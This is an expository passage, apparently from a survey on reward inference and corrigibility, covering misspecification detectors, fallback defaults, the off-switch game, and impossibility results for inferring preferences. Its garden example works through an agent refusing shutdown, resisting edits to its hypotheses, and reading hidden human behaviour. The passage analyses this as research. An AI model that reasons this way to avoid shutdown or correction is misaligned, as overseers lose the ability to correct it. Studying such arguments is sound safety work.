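Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push with the same effect, k is the number of joints the person can push on, and λ is a constant for how much people mind the effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1, and the gentlest push that lowers the cup by some amount has size 2. Someone who lowers the cup by that amount with an almost straight-down push of size 2.1 gets a β̂ of about 8.5. Someone who lowers it by the same amount with a mostly sideways push of size 5 gets about 0.17, so they probably weren't trying to lower the cup.

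The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and scales its reward weight update by that probability. If the probability is zero, the weights don't change. This is an ensemble of two models, one in which the person corrected a known feature and one in which any change to the known features is noise.

To calibrate the conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to push a seven-joint arm once each time it carried a cup. They told each person whether to correct the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person or its angle, so they knew the purpose of each push. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot's model included only some of these features. This estimate was significantly higher when the model included the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model,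 so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the participants didn't intend to teach it.

In the user study, the arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and for each fault the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Estimating β helped only when the robot lacked the feature. In those tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that trusted every push (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a push but does not teach it what the person wanted.

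### False alarms and missed errors

The 2020 paper extended the method to demonstrations, in which people moved the arm by hand from a cupboard to a table. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features (efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop) and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. If the most probable β was below a threshold for every combination, the robot would raise a flag.

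Twelve people gave demonstrations in each of four situations:

| What people were asked to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward, with high confidence for 10 of 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every reward |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some people, high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop |
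| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | An unclear result from a single demonstration, and the right reward from all 12 together |

In the third situation, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot's wrong hypothesis explained these paths well, so the detector did not flag them. The same problem occurs in Alice's maps, where the agent can explain her dislike of mud as a dislike of grass.

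The last situation produced the opposite error. Moving the cup straight down to the table and then sliding it along scores best for staying close to the table, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked careless even though the robot had the right feature. The paper acknowledges that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

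A single proxy reward is even harder to check. In Lavaland, the proxy and the true reward are both lists of weights on the same features, so the agent normally considers the proxy itself as a possible true reward. If the proxy were the true reward, no other proxy would have served Alice better in training. At least one hypothesis therefore always explains her choice perfectly, so the detector can't trigger.

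Several proxies can conflict, and a detector can use the conflict as evidence that the designer model is misspecified. Suppose ten designers who never had lava on their maps each choose, with equal probability, between a proxy that penalises lava and one that leaves it out, and five choose the penalty. At β = 3, the best hypothesis (A) gives a probability of about one in 20,000 to five or more penalties, so almost any threshold would catch the error. At β = 1, the probability is about one in ten, and the robot would probably continue. If all ten leave lava out, the detector would miss the error even at β = 3, because hypothesis A gives that outcome a probability of 62%.

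The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If learning from misread evidence is 20 times as bad as falling back unnecessarily, the agent should fall back whenever the probability of a misreading is above 1 in 21. To calculate that probability, it needs examples of inputs that its model explains wrongly. Bobu and colleagues could collect such examples because they told people what to correct. To collect them from reward designers, researchers would have to assign people an objective and leave some of the features out of the agent's model.

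### Choosing the default

Detecting that none of the designer models fits is useful only if the agent then has something better to do. Each fallback gives up something after a false alarm and can fail even when the detector is correct.

| Default | What a false alarm costs | What can go wrong when the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the written reward literally | The caution that inference adds | Arbitrary weights, such as Alice's for lava, control the robot |
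| Follow the last instruction | Any chance to do better than the person | The instruction may not fit the new situation, or may come from the wrong person |
| Ignore the input and carry on | A correction the robot could have used | The robot continues doing what the person objected to |
| Ask | The person's time | The robot may misread the answer too |
| Do nothing | The task | Stopping may itself be dangerous |

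Following the proxy literally suits a robot still in its training environment, where Alice has seen what the proxy does. It is a poor choice in Lavaland, where it leads the robot to drive into lava. Following the last instruction, which is the default in Milli and colleagues' ten-order check, works well when the robot lacks a feature that a competent person watching it can see. It doesn't help a robot working alone.

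Bobu and colleagues' robot ignores a correction it can't explain. Their 2020 paper recommends this for a robot that carries out its own task near a person, and recommends stopping to ask when the two are working together. Ignoring a push may be reasonable when the worst outcome is a cup at the wrong height, but a robot that treats a push as noise because none of its hypotheses explain it could also ignore someone trying to stop it from hurting her. A rule for discarding unexplained evidence should therefore exempt commands to stop.

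Zurek and colleagues give the person more control as the robot's confidence, β̂, falls. The person's share of control is 1/β̂, capped at 100%, so the robot supplies three quarters of the movement at β̂ = 4 and none at 1 or below. The robot then asks for demonstrations of the new task, learns a reward for it and adds that reward to its list, so it doesn't need the fallback the next time. This works for a person who is already steering, but not for a designer who wrote a reward in advance and isn't operating the robot.

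A robot can repair the model by asking questions if it knows what to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. Wide variation may mean that she doesn't care about the feature or that she was too busy with other features to control it, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

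In a test with 12 people and a real arm, new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected feature. The reward became slightly worse when the robot asked without explanation (by 0.018) or first showed what it had learned so far (by 0.016). The robot always named the right feature because the researchers chose it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector works with real people. The robot also can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list, so without a mud sensor it can't ask Alice about mud. If it believes she already tested on lava, it has no reason to ask about lava.

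A good question doesn't help if the robot misinterprets the answer. The queries of Mindermann and colleagues use the same kind of designer model as ordinary IRD, so a wrong assumption about how Alice chooses between rewards affects how the robot interprets her answers as well as her original proxy. An open question, such as "Is there anything on this map you didn't expect?", relies less on that model but requires the robot to understand a reply in ordinary language.

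Doing nothing is the fallback that needs the least interpretation. It is a good default for a robot parked on a lawn but a bad one for a car in fast traffic, so someone has to specify in advance what counts as safe in each setting. Frequent alarms also keep the robot from getting work done, which tempts the operator to adjust the threshold until the detector rarely goes off.

All five defaults depend on the alarm, and the errors that make an agent most confident often don't trigger it. A stop command that works whatever the agent believes, like the one Carey proposed, doesn't depend on the alarm, but someone has to notice the lava in time to use it.

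## Whether uncertainty about its goal keeps a far smarter agent correctable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the off-switch game, hopes that people can keep control of machines of any intelligence by never giving them a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. A capable machine with a fixed objective would resist interference, whereas one that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it, as in the off-switch game.

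Russell adds that if no further evidence could reduce the machine's uncertainty, it could average the possible objectives and pursue the average as though it were fixed. So uncertainty makes the machine defer only while it can still learn something from people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks uncertainty about its goal won't keep an agent far smarter than people correctable. He argues that such an agent will learn what it can from people and then stop deferring to them, and that it will resist correction even earlier because it can foresee this. The full argument appears in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, and Russell and Yudkowsky debated it in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

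### Three gardens

Suppose Alice gives a very capable agent a plot of land. The agent thinks she is equally likely to want an orchard, a wildflower meadow or a vegetable garden. A perfect garden of the right kind is worth 1 to her. If the agent plants a third of the plot with each, the result is worth 0.40 whichever she wants. If she switches the agent off and plants the garden herself, she will choose the right kind but do it less well, so the result is worth 0.60.

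With only these two options, the agent prefers to let her switch it off. In general, it defers when

average over candidates of U(agent's best compromise) < average over candidates of U(what people would do if that candidate were right)

where U is the value of the outcome under the candidate in question. The condition is easy to meet when the agent has many dissimilar candidates. With a hundred kinds of garden and an equal share of land for each, the compromise might be worth about 0.01, so even a clumsy gardener would do better. It is harder to meet when there are few candidates and they combine well. Arbital's example is an AI that thinks people want either paperclips or staples. A universe filled with half of each would probably score higher on average than anything people would do.

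The agent also has a third option. It can refuse to be switched off, watch Alice until it knows which garden she wants, and then plant that one. Suppose the delay costs 0.05:

| What the agent does | Value if she wants one of the three gardens | Value if she wants an open lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Plants a third of each | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Lets Alice switch it off | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Stays on, watches her, then plants | 0.95 | 0.05 |

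The agent considers only the middle column, so it defers only if the third option is missing. But suppose Alice wants a lawn for her children to play on. A lawn is not among the agent's hypotheses, so it settles on whichever garden best fits what it sees and plants the whole plot. It expects this to be worth 0.95 to her, but it is worth only 0.05. She would have reached 0.60 on her own.

### Resisting before the learning starts

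The agent can predict that it will learn which garden Alice wants, but not which one it will be, because under Bayes' rule the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present belief. It therefore compares 0.60 with 0.95 today, and has a reason to protect itself from the off switch while it is still completely unsure what she wants.

The agent doesn't need to be confident that watching her will work. If watching fails and it has to plant the compromise late, the result is worth 0.35, so refusing is still better on average if the chance that watching works is above 42%.

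In the 2022 exchange, Russell replied that an agent that starts with a weak prior will act cautiously and ask permission while it learns. Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain about its goal. He argued that the agent will foresee that moment and defend itself now. Russell also pointed out that "keep watching" is a plan, so the agent should ask about that too unless watching is certain to be harmless, in which case nobody has a reason to object.

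Russell's answer works if the agent takes Alice's order to shut down as good evidence that staying on would be bad for her. But an agent that expects to produce 0.95 could instead conclude that she gave the order because she underestimates it. The smarter it is compared with her, the more often it will be right. As in the off-switch game, a confident agent defers only to someone who almost never makes a mistake.

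*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the off-switch researchers' own caveat that an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide.

The same problem arises if Alice's engineers notice that the agent has never considered lawns and try to add them to its hypotheses. Its current beliefs imply that nobody wants a lawn, so it would expect a version of itself that might lay one to be a worse gardener. It therefore has the same reason to resist the edit as it had to resist the off switch.

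### Making people harder to read

A designer might try to preserve the agent's uncertainty by making Alice's behaviour uninformative. Suppose she plants the same garden whatever she wants. The agent will prefer to be switched off only if that garden does well under all three hypotheses, say 0.60 under each. But then the agent could plant the same garden itself and probably tend it better, so it gains nothing by letting her take over. If her garden does depend on what she wants, the agent can use it to learn what she wants.

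Removing any link between her behaviour and the right answer doesn't help either, because the agent would then have no reason to think she would plant the right garden. It would average the three candidates and pursue the result like a fixed objective, as Russell's condition implies.

The designer could instead hide Alice's behaviour from the agent while leaving it informative. This would work for as long as the agent believed it had no way to find out. A far smarter agent could probably work out the answer from her shopping or her letters, or ask her.

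### When refusing is the right choice

If Alice does want one of the three gardens, the agent that refuses to shut down gives her 0.95 instead of 0.60, so refusing is right by her own standards. A defender of assistance games can therefore argue that the harm came from the agent's prior, which gave the lawn zero probability, and not from a problem with deference. Any designer would have to fix that prior anyway. In the 2022 exchange, Russell similarly objected that the argument needs a prior that rules out everything except a few very bad objectives.

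As with Carey's sign error, a small change to the prior would make the agent defer to Alice again. If the agent gave a 1% probability to Alice wanting none of the three gardens, and expected her to order a shutdown every time in that case and 5% of the time otherwise, it would obey her second order.

However, including the true objective in the prior is not enough. An agent could in principle start with every objective that a computer program can express, and a wrong model of Alice could still make it confident in the wrong one, as in the lava example.

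Yudkowsky agreed in the exchange that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, so looking for one is progress. An agent with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but if the engineers left out one line of code, the agent wouldn't let them add it afterwards.

Russell replied that a small error might not matter, because people would probably be far better off than on their own if the agent's final objective still gave them 99.9% of what the true one would. In the garden example, refusing to shut down does no harm as long as the final plan is worth more than 0.60 to Alice. Yudkowsky expects that, under any learning rule anyone can state today, the final plan would destroy everything people value. Astral Codex Ten sees the main disagreement as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

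The engineers have to decide without knowing who is right. If they think the agent's hypotheses include the truth with probability s, an agent that refuses to shut down is worth 0.95s + 0.05(1 − s) to Alice on average. This exceeds 0.60 only if s is above 61%. If a wrong plan were worth −10 to her instead of 0.05, s would have to be above 97%. The agent itself always takes s to be 100%, because it doesn't consider the possibility that the truth lies outside its hypotheses.

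Some researchers conclude that making an agent uncertain about its goal doesn't remove the need to specify value learning correctly. People want the agent to be correctable in case they get the learning procedure wrong. But what the agent believes after seeing all the evidence depends on that procedure, so if the procedure is wrong, the agent stops being uncertain while it still needs correction.

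Uncertainty could still help for a while. The agent may take a long time to run out of things to learn, and models of people might improve fast enough that acting on the current best guess is always acceptable. The agent might also learn early on that people want to be able to stop it. If being overruled lowers the outcome's value to Alice by 0.40, the third option is worth only 0.55 and the agent shuts down. But she would have to mind more for a more capable agent to defer. If its garden were worth 3 to her even after the delay, it would defer only if being overruled lowered that value by more than 2.4. The agent also has to infer how much she minds, so the same modelling errors can affect that estimate.

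### Evidence that none of its hypotheses explains

A good reasoner that sees something nearly impossible under all its hypotheses should suspect that it has missed one. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would soon stop trusting their astronomy. On this view, an agent that had settled on the vegetable garden would reconsider if Alice were visibly frightened and kept trying to stop it. People would lose its cooperation only by making unreasonable demands, and no rational agent would let someone change its mind forever without good reason.

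Suppose the agent thinks Alice orders a shutdown by mistake 5% of the time, and sees a one-in-a-million chance that its list of hypotheses is missing one that would explain such orders. Seven independent mistakes in a row have a probability of about one in 1.3 billion, so after seven orders the agent should favour a missing hypothesis over repeated mistakes by more than 1,000 to one. But if it thinks a single misunderstanding caused all seven orders, they count as one, and the probability of a missing hypothesis rises only to 0.002%. Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gives a similar example in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. An AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream may attribute your request for chocolate to a bias against admitting your plain tastes.

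The agent also needs a reason to keep doubting itself after it has revised its hypotheses. Arbital points out that when an agent sees people approaching the shutdown button, it will normally update on this and then trust its new beliefs. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that any conclusion it reached would be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a near-perfect predictor tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose.

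*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* reaches a similar conclusion. Under the original idea of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the agent must understand that it may be flawed, and developers must ensure that further learning doesn't remove this understanding. A toy prior that permanently preserves a particular belief is easy to write, but building one into a general reasoner that has to become confident about almost everything else would be much harder.

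### Repeated decisions, mistakes and the cost of asking

In the off-switch game, the robot is guaranteed to defer to the person when it makes one decision, she never errs, and asking her carries no penalty. Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax these assumptions one at a time.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and Alice tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply, because her answer shows that the action is bad. But with 99 rounds left, it can still learn whether the second action is good. If that action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round, staying on is worth 49.5 on average and shutting down is worth 0. The robot therefore stays on, does nothing this round, and proposes the second action in the next.

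Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving Alice a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the robot down. If she still chooses shutdown, the robot can infer that neither action is worth taking, so it has no reason to stay on. This fix assumes she knows the value of everything the robot might propose.

People also make mistakes, which weakens the robot's reason to obey, and they probably make more when judging long, complicated plans. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking people about one small action at a time, because small actions are easier to judge. A commenter on their post objects that people can't safely approve individual bits sent over the internet, even though each bit is as small as an action can be.

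Asking about a small action can take more of Alice's time and attention than it is worth. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being worth +1 and a 1% chance of being worth −2. Going ahead is worth 0.97 on average, and asking Alice first raises this to 0.99 if she never makes mistakes. If she values the time and attention each question takes at 0.05, the robot will act without asking. That may be what she wants, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be too annoying to keep.

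The robots in this analysis mostly fail in mild ways. A robot that refuses to shut down usually waits or proposes something else, and is unlikely to carry out the plan that Alice has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating correctability as a matter of degree and studying how safe robots are when they fall slightly short of it. But their analysis assumes that the robot's model of Alice is right, or wrong only in underestimating how often she makes mistakes. It doesn't cover the lawn example, because the robot there expects that no answer from Alice could show that its plan is bad.

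### When the agent and the person know different things

As in the example of Alice and the weather, an agent can have a reason to bypass a person who never misjudges when the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* works through a fuller case, in which Alice wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

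| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, Alice should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0. This policy is worth 1 on average. The pair can do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

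Obvious remedies, such as giving the human more information, can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks Alice when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one of its two kinds of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but she gets to decide less often. The paper also constructs cases in which the assistant asks less because it knows less, or because it can send her more messages.

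The assistant can always defer to Alice without loss if she already knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that she knows. A far smarter agent that has learned all it can from people therefore has no need to defer. In theory, it could still always defer to Alice without loss if it first told her everything it had observed. But the proof assumes that she can make perfect use of whatever it tells her.

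*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It might not value learning, since the principle that free information can't hurt holds only for some ways of making decisions. Even if it does, it might not be certain that deferring will teach it what people actually prefer.

### Deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty

Other proposals try to make an agent accept shutdown whatever it believes about human preferences. *The Veto Variable* describes one by Thornley, in which the agent has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to delay its shutdown, even if it were certain of its goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the uncertainty but makes each human action include an instruction to shut down or stay on.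 It requires that blocking a shutdown is never the agent's best option when people ask for one, and that causing a shutdown is never its best option when they don't.

Another approach relies on training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that an agent which roughly shares its overseers' preferences would know that they want its remaining flaws fixed, and would help to fix them. Training would then only need to bring the agent's preferences close enough to those of its overseers. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this approach to testing a cargo ship on a lake. Engineers can fix every leak they find there and still know little about how the ship will hold up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers can likewise fix every fault that shows up in tests without learning what an AI will want after years of research and self-improvement.

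*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts a goal that developers have already chosen into one that allows updates. An agent with the converted goal shuts down when people press the shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues the original goal. An extension covers any new agents the agent creates.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five, ranked by weight. These example weights satisfy the paper's conditions for a task worth between −1 and 1, provided that harmful side effects incur a large enough penalty on the fourth reward:

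| What the agent gets rewarded for | Example weight |
|---|---|
| Waiting for approval, rather than acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
| Keeping the off switch as usable as it was | 7 |
| Telling the truth | 6 |
| Not closing off other goals that people might have | 5 |
| Doing the task | 1 |

In the garden example, refusing to shut down gained the agent 0.35. Here, the agent loses 20 points on the first reward alone if it acts without approval, because its score there falls from +1 to −1. It waits for Alice even if it is certain that she wants vegetables, so she can stop it before it digs up the lawn. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game the agent always waits, whatever each side knows and even if the person makes mistakes.

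An agent that always waits for approval isn't necessarily useful or harmless. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do harm on average if the person approves bad plans. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the person stops the agent whenever their information suggests that shutdown would be better. Waiting for approval each time also brings back the problem that Freedman and Gleave describe.

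The guarantee is much weaker when the agent can plan ahead over many steps. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. Its conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below 0.1, meaning that the agent values a reward one step away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Over ten steps, the bound on the chance of failure is then more than a billion times the agent's learning and planning error relative to the safety margins. So the theorem covers only agents that barely look ahead, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns an agent that resists shutdown because of what it expects to learn later.

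The five rewards also have to measure what they are meant to. Nayebi suggests using existing tests of factual accuracy for the third. He says these tests work for chats of about 4,000 tokens but would need much richer data for agents that work for hours. He also proves that if an attacker rewrites the rewards, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever resist correction. Such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. An auditor can still check efficiently whether an agent will misbehave within a fixed number of steps.

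## Whether human error can be modelled well enough for an agent that outperforms people

A machine can match its designer by copying her behaviour, but to outperform her it has to identify her mistakes and avoid them. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano argues that identifying them would be difficult even with unlimited data and computing power.

Christiano imagines an agent with a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The agent has to work out from this table roughly what the person wants. Nobody knows how to do this in general.

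Researchers usually improve a model of a person by making its predictions more accurate, but even perfect predictions only let an agent do exactly what she would have done. To do better, the agent needs a model of her errors, because that model determines what the agent does differently.

Reward designers present the same problem. In the hunger-and-thirst game, one participant wrote a reward that made the agent drink forever. Suppose an agent knew exactly which reward each participant would write for every possible game. It still could not tell whether this participant wanted an agent that drinks or wanted one that eats and made a mistake about how rewards add up, because both explanations predict the same rewards.

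Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave almost rationally. Such models probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that describing how people fall short of their goals is no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong proved a version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all her rationality and biases. A pair fits the person if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what she does.

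For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching someone therefore can't rule out any reward function unless the agent assumes something about how she plans.

An agent that can't rule out any reward function can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

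Suppose Alice always walks round lava, because she dislikes it. All these pairs fit her behaviour:

| Alice's reward function | Her planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is bad | Mostly sensible, with some biases | She sometimes makes mistakes, which the agent should correct |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake |
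| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and does what Alice does | She doesn't want anything |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Everything she does is a mistake |
| Lava is good | The sensible planner, applied to the opposite of its reward | She wants to reach lava and always fails |

Watching her in more environments doesn't help. Each of these planners could reproduce her behaviour there too.

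When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits Alice contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth pairs in the table need only a few lines of code beyond a description of her behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible.

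The first pair probably needs much more detail, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed after they thought of the last digits of their social security number, and it changed more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and the order of questions can change how a person judges her own values. A sensible pair therefore contains many choices that the person's behaviour doesn't settle. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair.

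If the simplest pair is 100 bits shorter than the sensible one, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit favours the simplest pair by about 10³⁰ to one. Both pairs predict Alice's behaviour perfectly, so no amount of evidence changes these odds. The last pair in the table is longer than the first by only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward function from its opposite.

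The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. Mindermann and Armstrong rule this out by requiring a reasonable language, in which operations such as negating a reward or finding its maximum are short.

### What the theorem means for a written reward

In IRD, the designer model does the job of the planner, and it assumes that β is positive.

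The proxies Alice writes can't show that β is positive. A designer with true weights w and skill β writes each proxy with the same probability as a designer with weights −w and skill −β, because the two minus signs cancel. The second designer wants the opposite of the first and reliably writes rewards that produce what she doesn't want.

At β = 1, Alice writes the detour proxy with probability 0.83 if the dirt detour is worth 1.6 more to her than the grass shortcut, and with probability 0.17 if it is worth 1.6 less. If the agent instead thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the detour proxy has a probability of 0.5 under both preferences. The agent then learns nothing from it, and even a thousand proxies would leave the odds between the two preferences unchanged.

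No engineer would give β = −1 even odds, because people generally try to get what they want. But the agent can't learn this assumption about people from their proxies. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of assumption normative, and compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that factual statements alone never imply what ought to be.

A positive β rules out the opposite reward but doesn't identify Alice's systematic mistakes. To identify them, the agent needs further assumptions, for example that designers often forget that rewards add up over time. Mindermann and Armstrong are hopeful about finding a small set of assumptions that is enough. People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

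### Learning people's biases from data

Engineers could try to learn the planner from examples instead of writing it down. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven cells carried a reward or penalty.

Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed, or overvalued immediate rewards, with or without anticipating this weakness. Each type also had a noisy version, for 12 types in total.

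A neural network acted as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and producing behaviour. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way on every map, and tried two ways around the impossibility theorem:

1. **Known rewards.** They gave the network 7,000 examples of behaviour along with the true rewards, so that it could learn the person's biases. They then fixed the network and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 further examples.
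2. **Near-optimal people.** They first trained the network to plan perfectly, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they reproduced the person's behaviour.

For comparison, the same network was trained on simulated people who either were optimal or followed the Boltzmann rule. The score was how much true reward a perfect planner earned when it optimized the inferred reward.

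| What the method assumes | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over the 12 types |
|---|---|
| Only that people plan the same way on every map | 2.6% |
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People follow the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| People start out near-optimal, and the network learns their biases | 86.4% |
| The true rewards are known for some tasks | 89.5% |

The first row illustrates the theorem. Without an assumption linking behaviour to preferences, the inferred rewards were almost useless, even though the network could reproduce the behaviour.

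Learning the biases beat both standard assumptions on average, but replacing the neural network planner with an exact calculation raised the score for a perfectly rational person from about 87% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network planner was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more mixed, since the exact calculation did best for all six noise-free types of person, including the biased ones, but scored only 8.7% for two of the noisy types and 71.9% on average.

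The test was also lenient, because the score depended mostly on finding the cell with the highest reward, as Shah told Filan in a podcast interview. A biased person usually still reaches that cell, so a method can score well even if it misunderstands her biases. Real designers' mistakes can change which outcome looks best, as the drinking reward did.

In the same interview, Shah explained that an agent that assumes people are rational can always invent preferences to fit their mistakes. Such an agent might see someone wear a seatbelt and eat a lot of cake, and conclude that she minds dying in an accident but not dying from the effects of eating cake. By adding detail to the reward function, the agent can explain almost any inconsistency this way.

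If the agent knows a person's bias, her irrational choices can reveal more about her preferences than rational ones would. *Human irrationality* describes a person who must choose which way to move near a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

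Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared eight models of real people. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions of a game based on Minecraft, in which players place and break blocks. The models included some that only maximise reward, some that only imitate people, and some that combine imitation with planning. The best of each kind compares with the real players as follows:

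| Model | Error in predicting people's moves when building alone (lower is better) | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Combines both | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Assistants trained with the combined models seemed to help most. This supports Shah and colleagues' 2019 recommendation that agents use a middle ground between purely learned models and fixed assumptions about people.

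The combined model still doesn't separate people's goals from their mistakes on its own. The researchers knew each player's goal because the player saw the target house as a transparent blueprint, so they could treat everything else as the player's way of pursuing it. Booth and colleagues collected similar data from reward designers in the hunger-and-thirst study, but from only 30 people, while Shah and colleagues' network learned from 7,000 examples.

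### Why a stronger optimiser makes errors more costly

An agent that copies Alice stays in situations she knows, but one that searches for better plans than hers will also find plans she never imagined. Some of those plans may score well only because the agent has inferred the wrong reward.

Suppose an agent's inferred reward is right about ordinary plans, which are worth between 0 and 1 to Alice. One plan in a million exploits an error in the inferred reward, so the agent rates it 10 when it is worth −10 to Alice. The agent compares a number of random plans and picks the one it rates highest.

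| Plans the agent compares | Chance it picks a harmful plan | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | −0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −5.95 |

The inferred reward is the same in every row. A weak agent does well with this reward because it rarely finds the harmful plans. Someone could conclude from tests on the weak agent that the inference works, but giving the same reward to a much stronger agent would produce the result in the bottom row.

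A more capable agent might also understand people better, which could make such errors rarer. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour. But Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that an agent with perfect predictions still can't tell what the person wants. Greater intelligence helps only if the agent has the right assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

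### How much information a safe reward would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much a designer would have to specify to make a very capable agent safe. In their model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward and the proxy are both consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

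They compare the agent with two baselines. The first is the best behaviour possible without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network would fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best result from a capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent might change the world beyond recognition, so its result is typically much worse than the fallen robot's. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between the two baselines.

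The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to keep performance at or above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ v)

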